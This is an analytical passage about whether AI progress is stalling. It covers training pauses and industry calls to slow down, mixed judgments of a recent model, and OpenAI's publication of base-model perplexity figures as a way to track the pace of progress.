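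Unlike a delayed release, a pause in training stops progress for a time, but it isn't evidence of how far progress could go. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown as a bottleneck, and it could keep AI below its technical limits for as long as governments or companies maintained it. That would be difficult to sustain. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

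A pause could also hide a real plateau, since a company whose models had stopped improving might prefer to say it was being careful. The best evidence is how good the models released afterwards are, and for GPT-6.2 Astra that evidence is mixed. Mowshowitz judged it more intelligent but in many ways less useful in *AI #197* in early December, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. One user's impression can't establish a trend, but a safety problem that makes a model less useful is different from a limit on what it can learn.

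In November OpenAI published a series of figures that could help to separate these cases. They track the perplexity of its base models, which are the models before later stages of training. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so a model with a loss of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI suggested that other companies publish the same measure, to help the industry track and control the pace of progress. If a company withheld its finished products but kept training base models and reporting their perplexity, outsiders could see whether those models were still improving. Perplexity would be a weaker guide to capability, because reasoning can improve a lot while the average loss barely changes.
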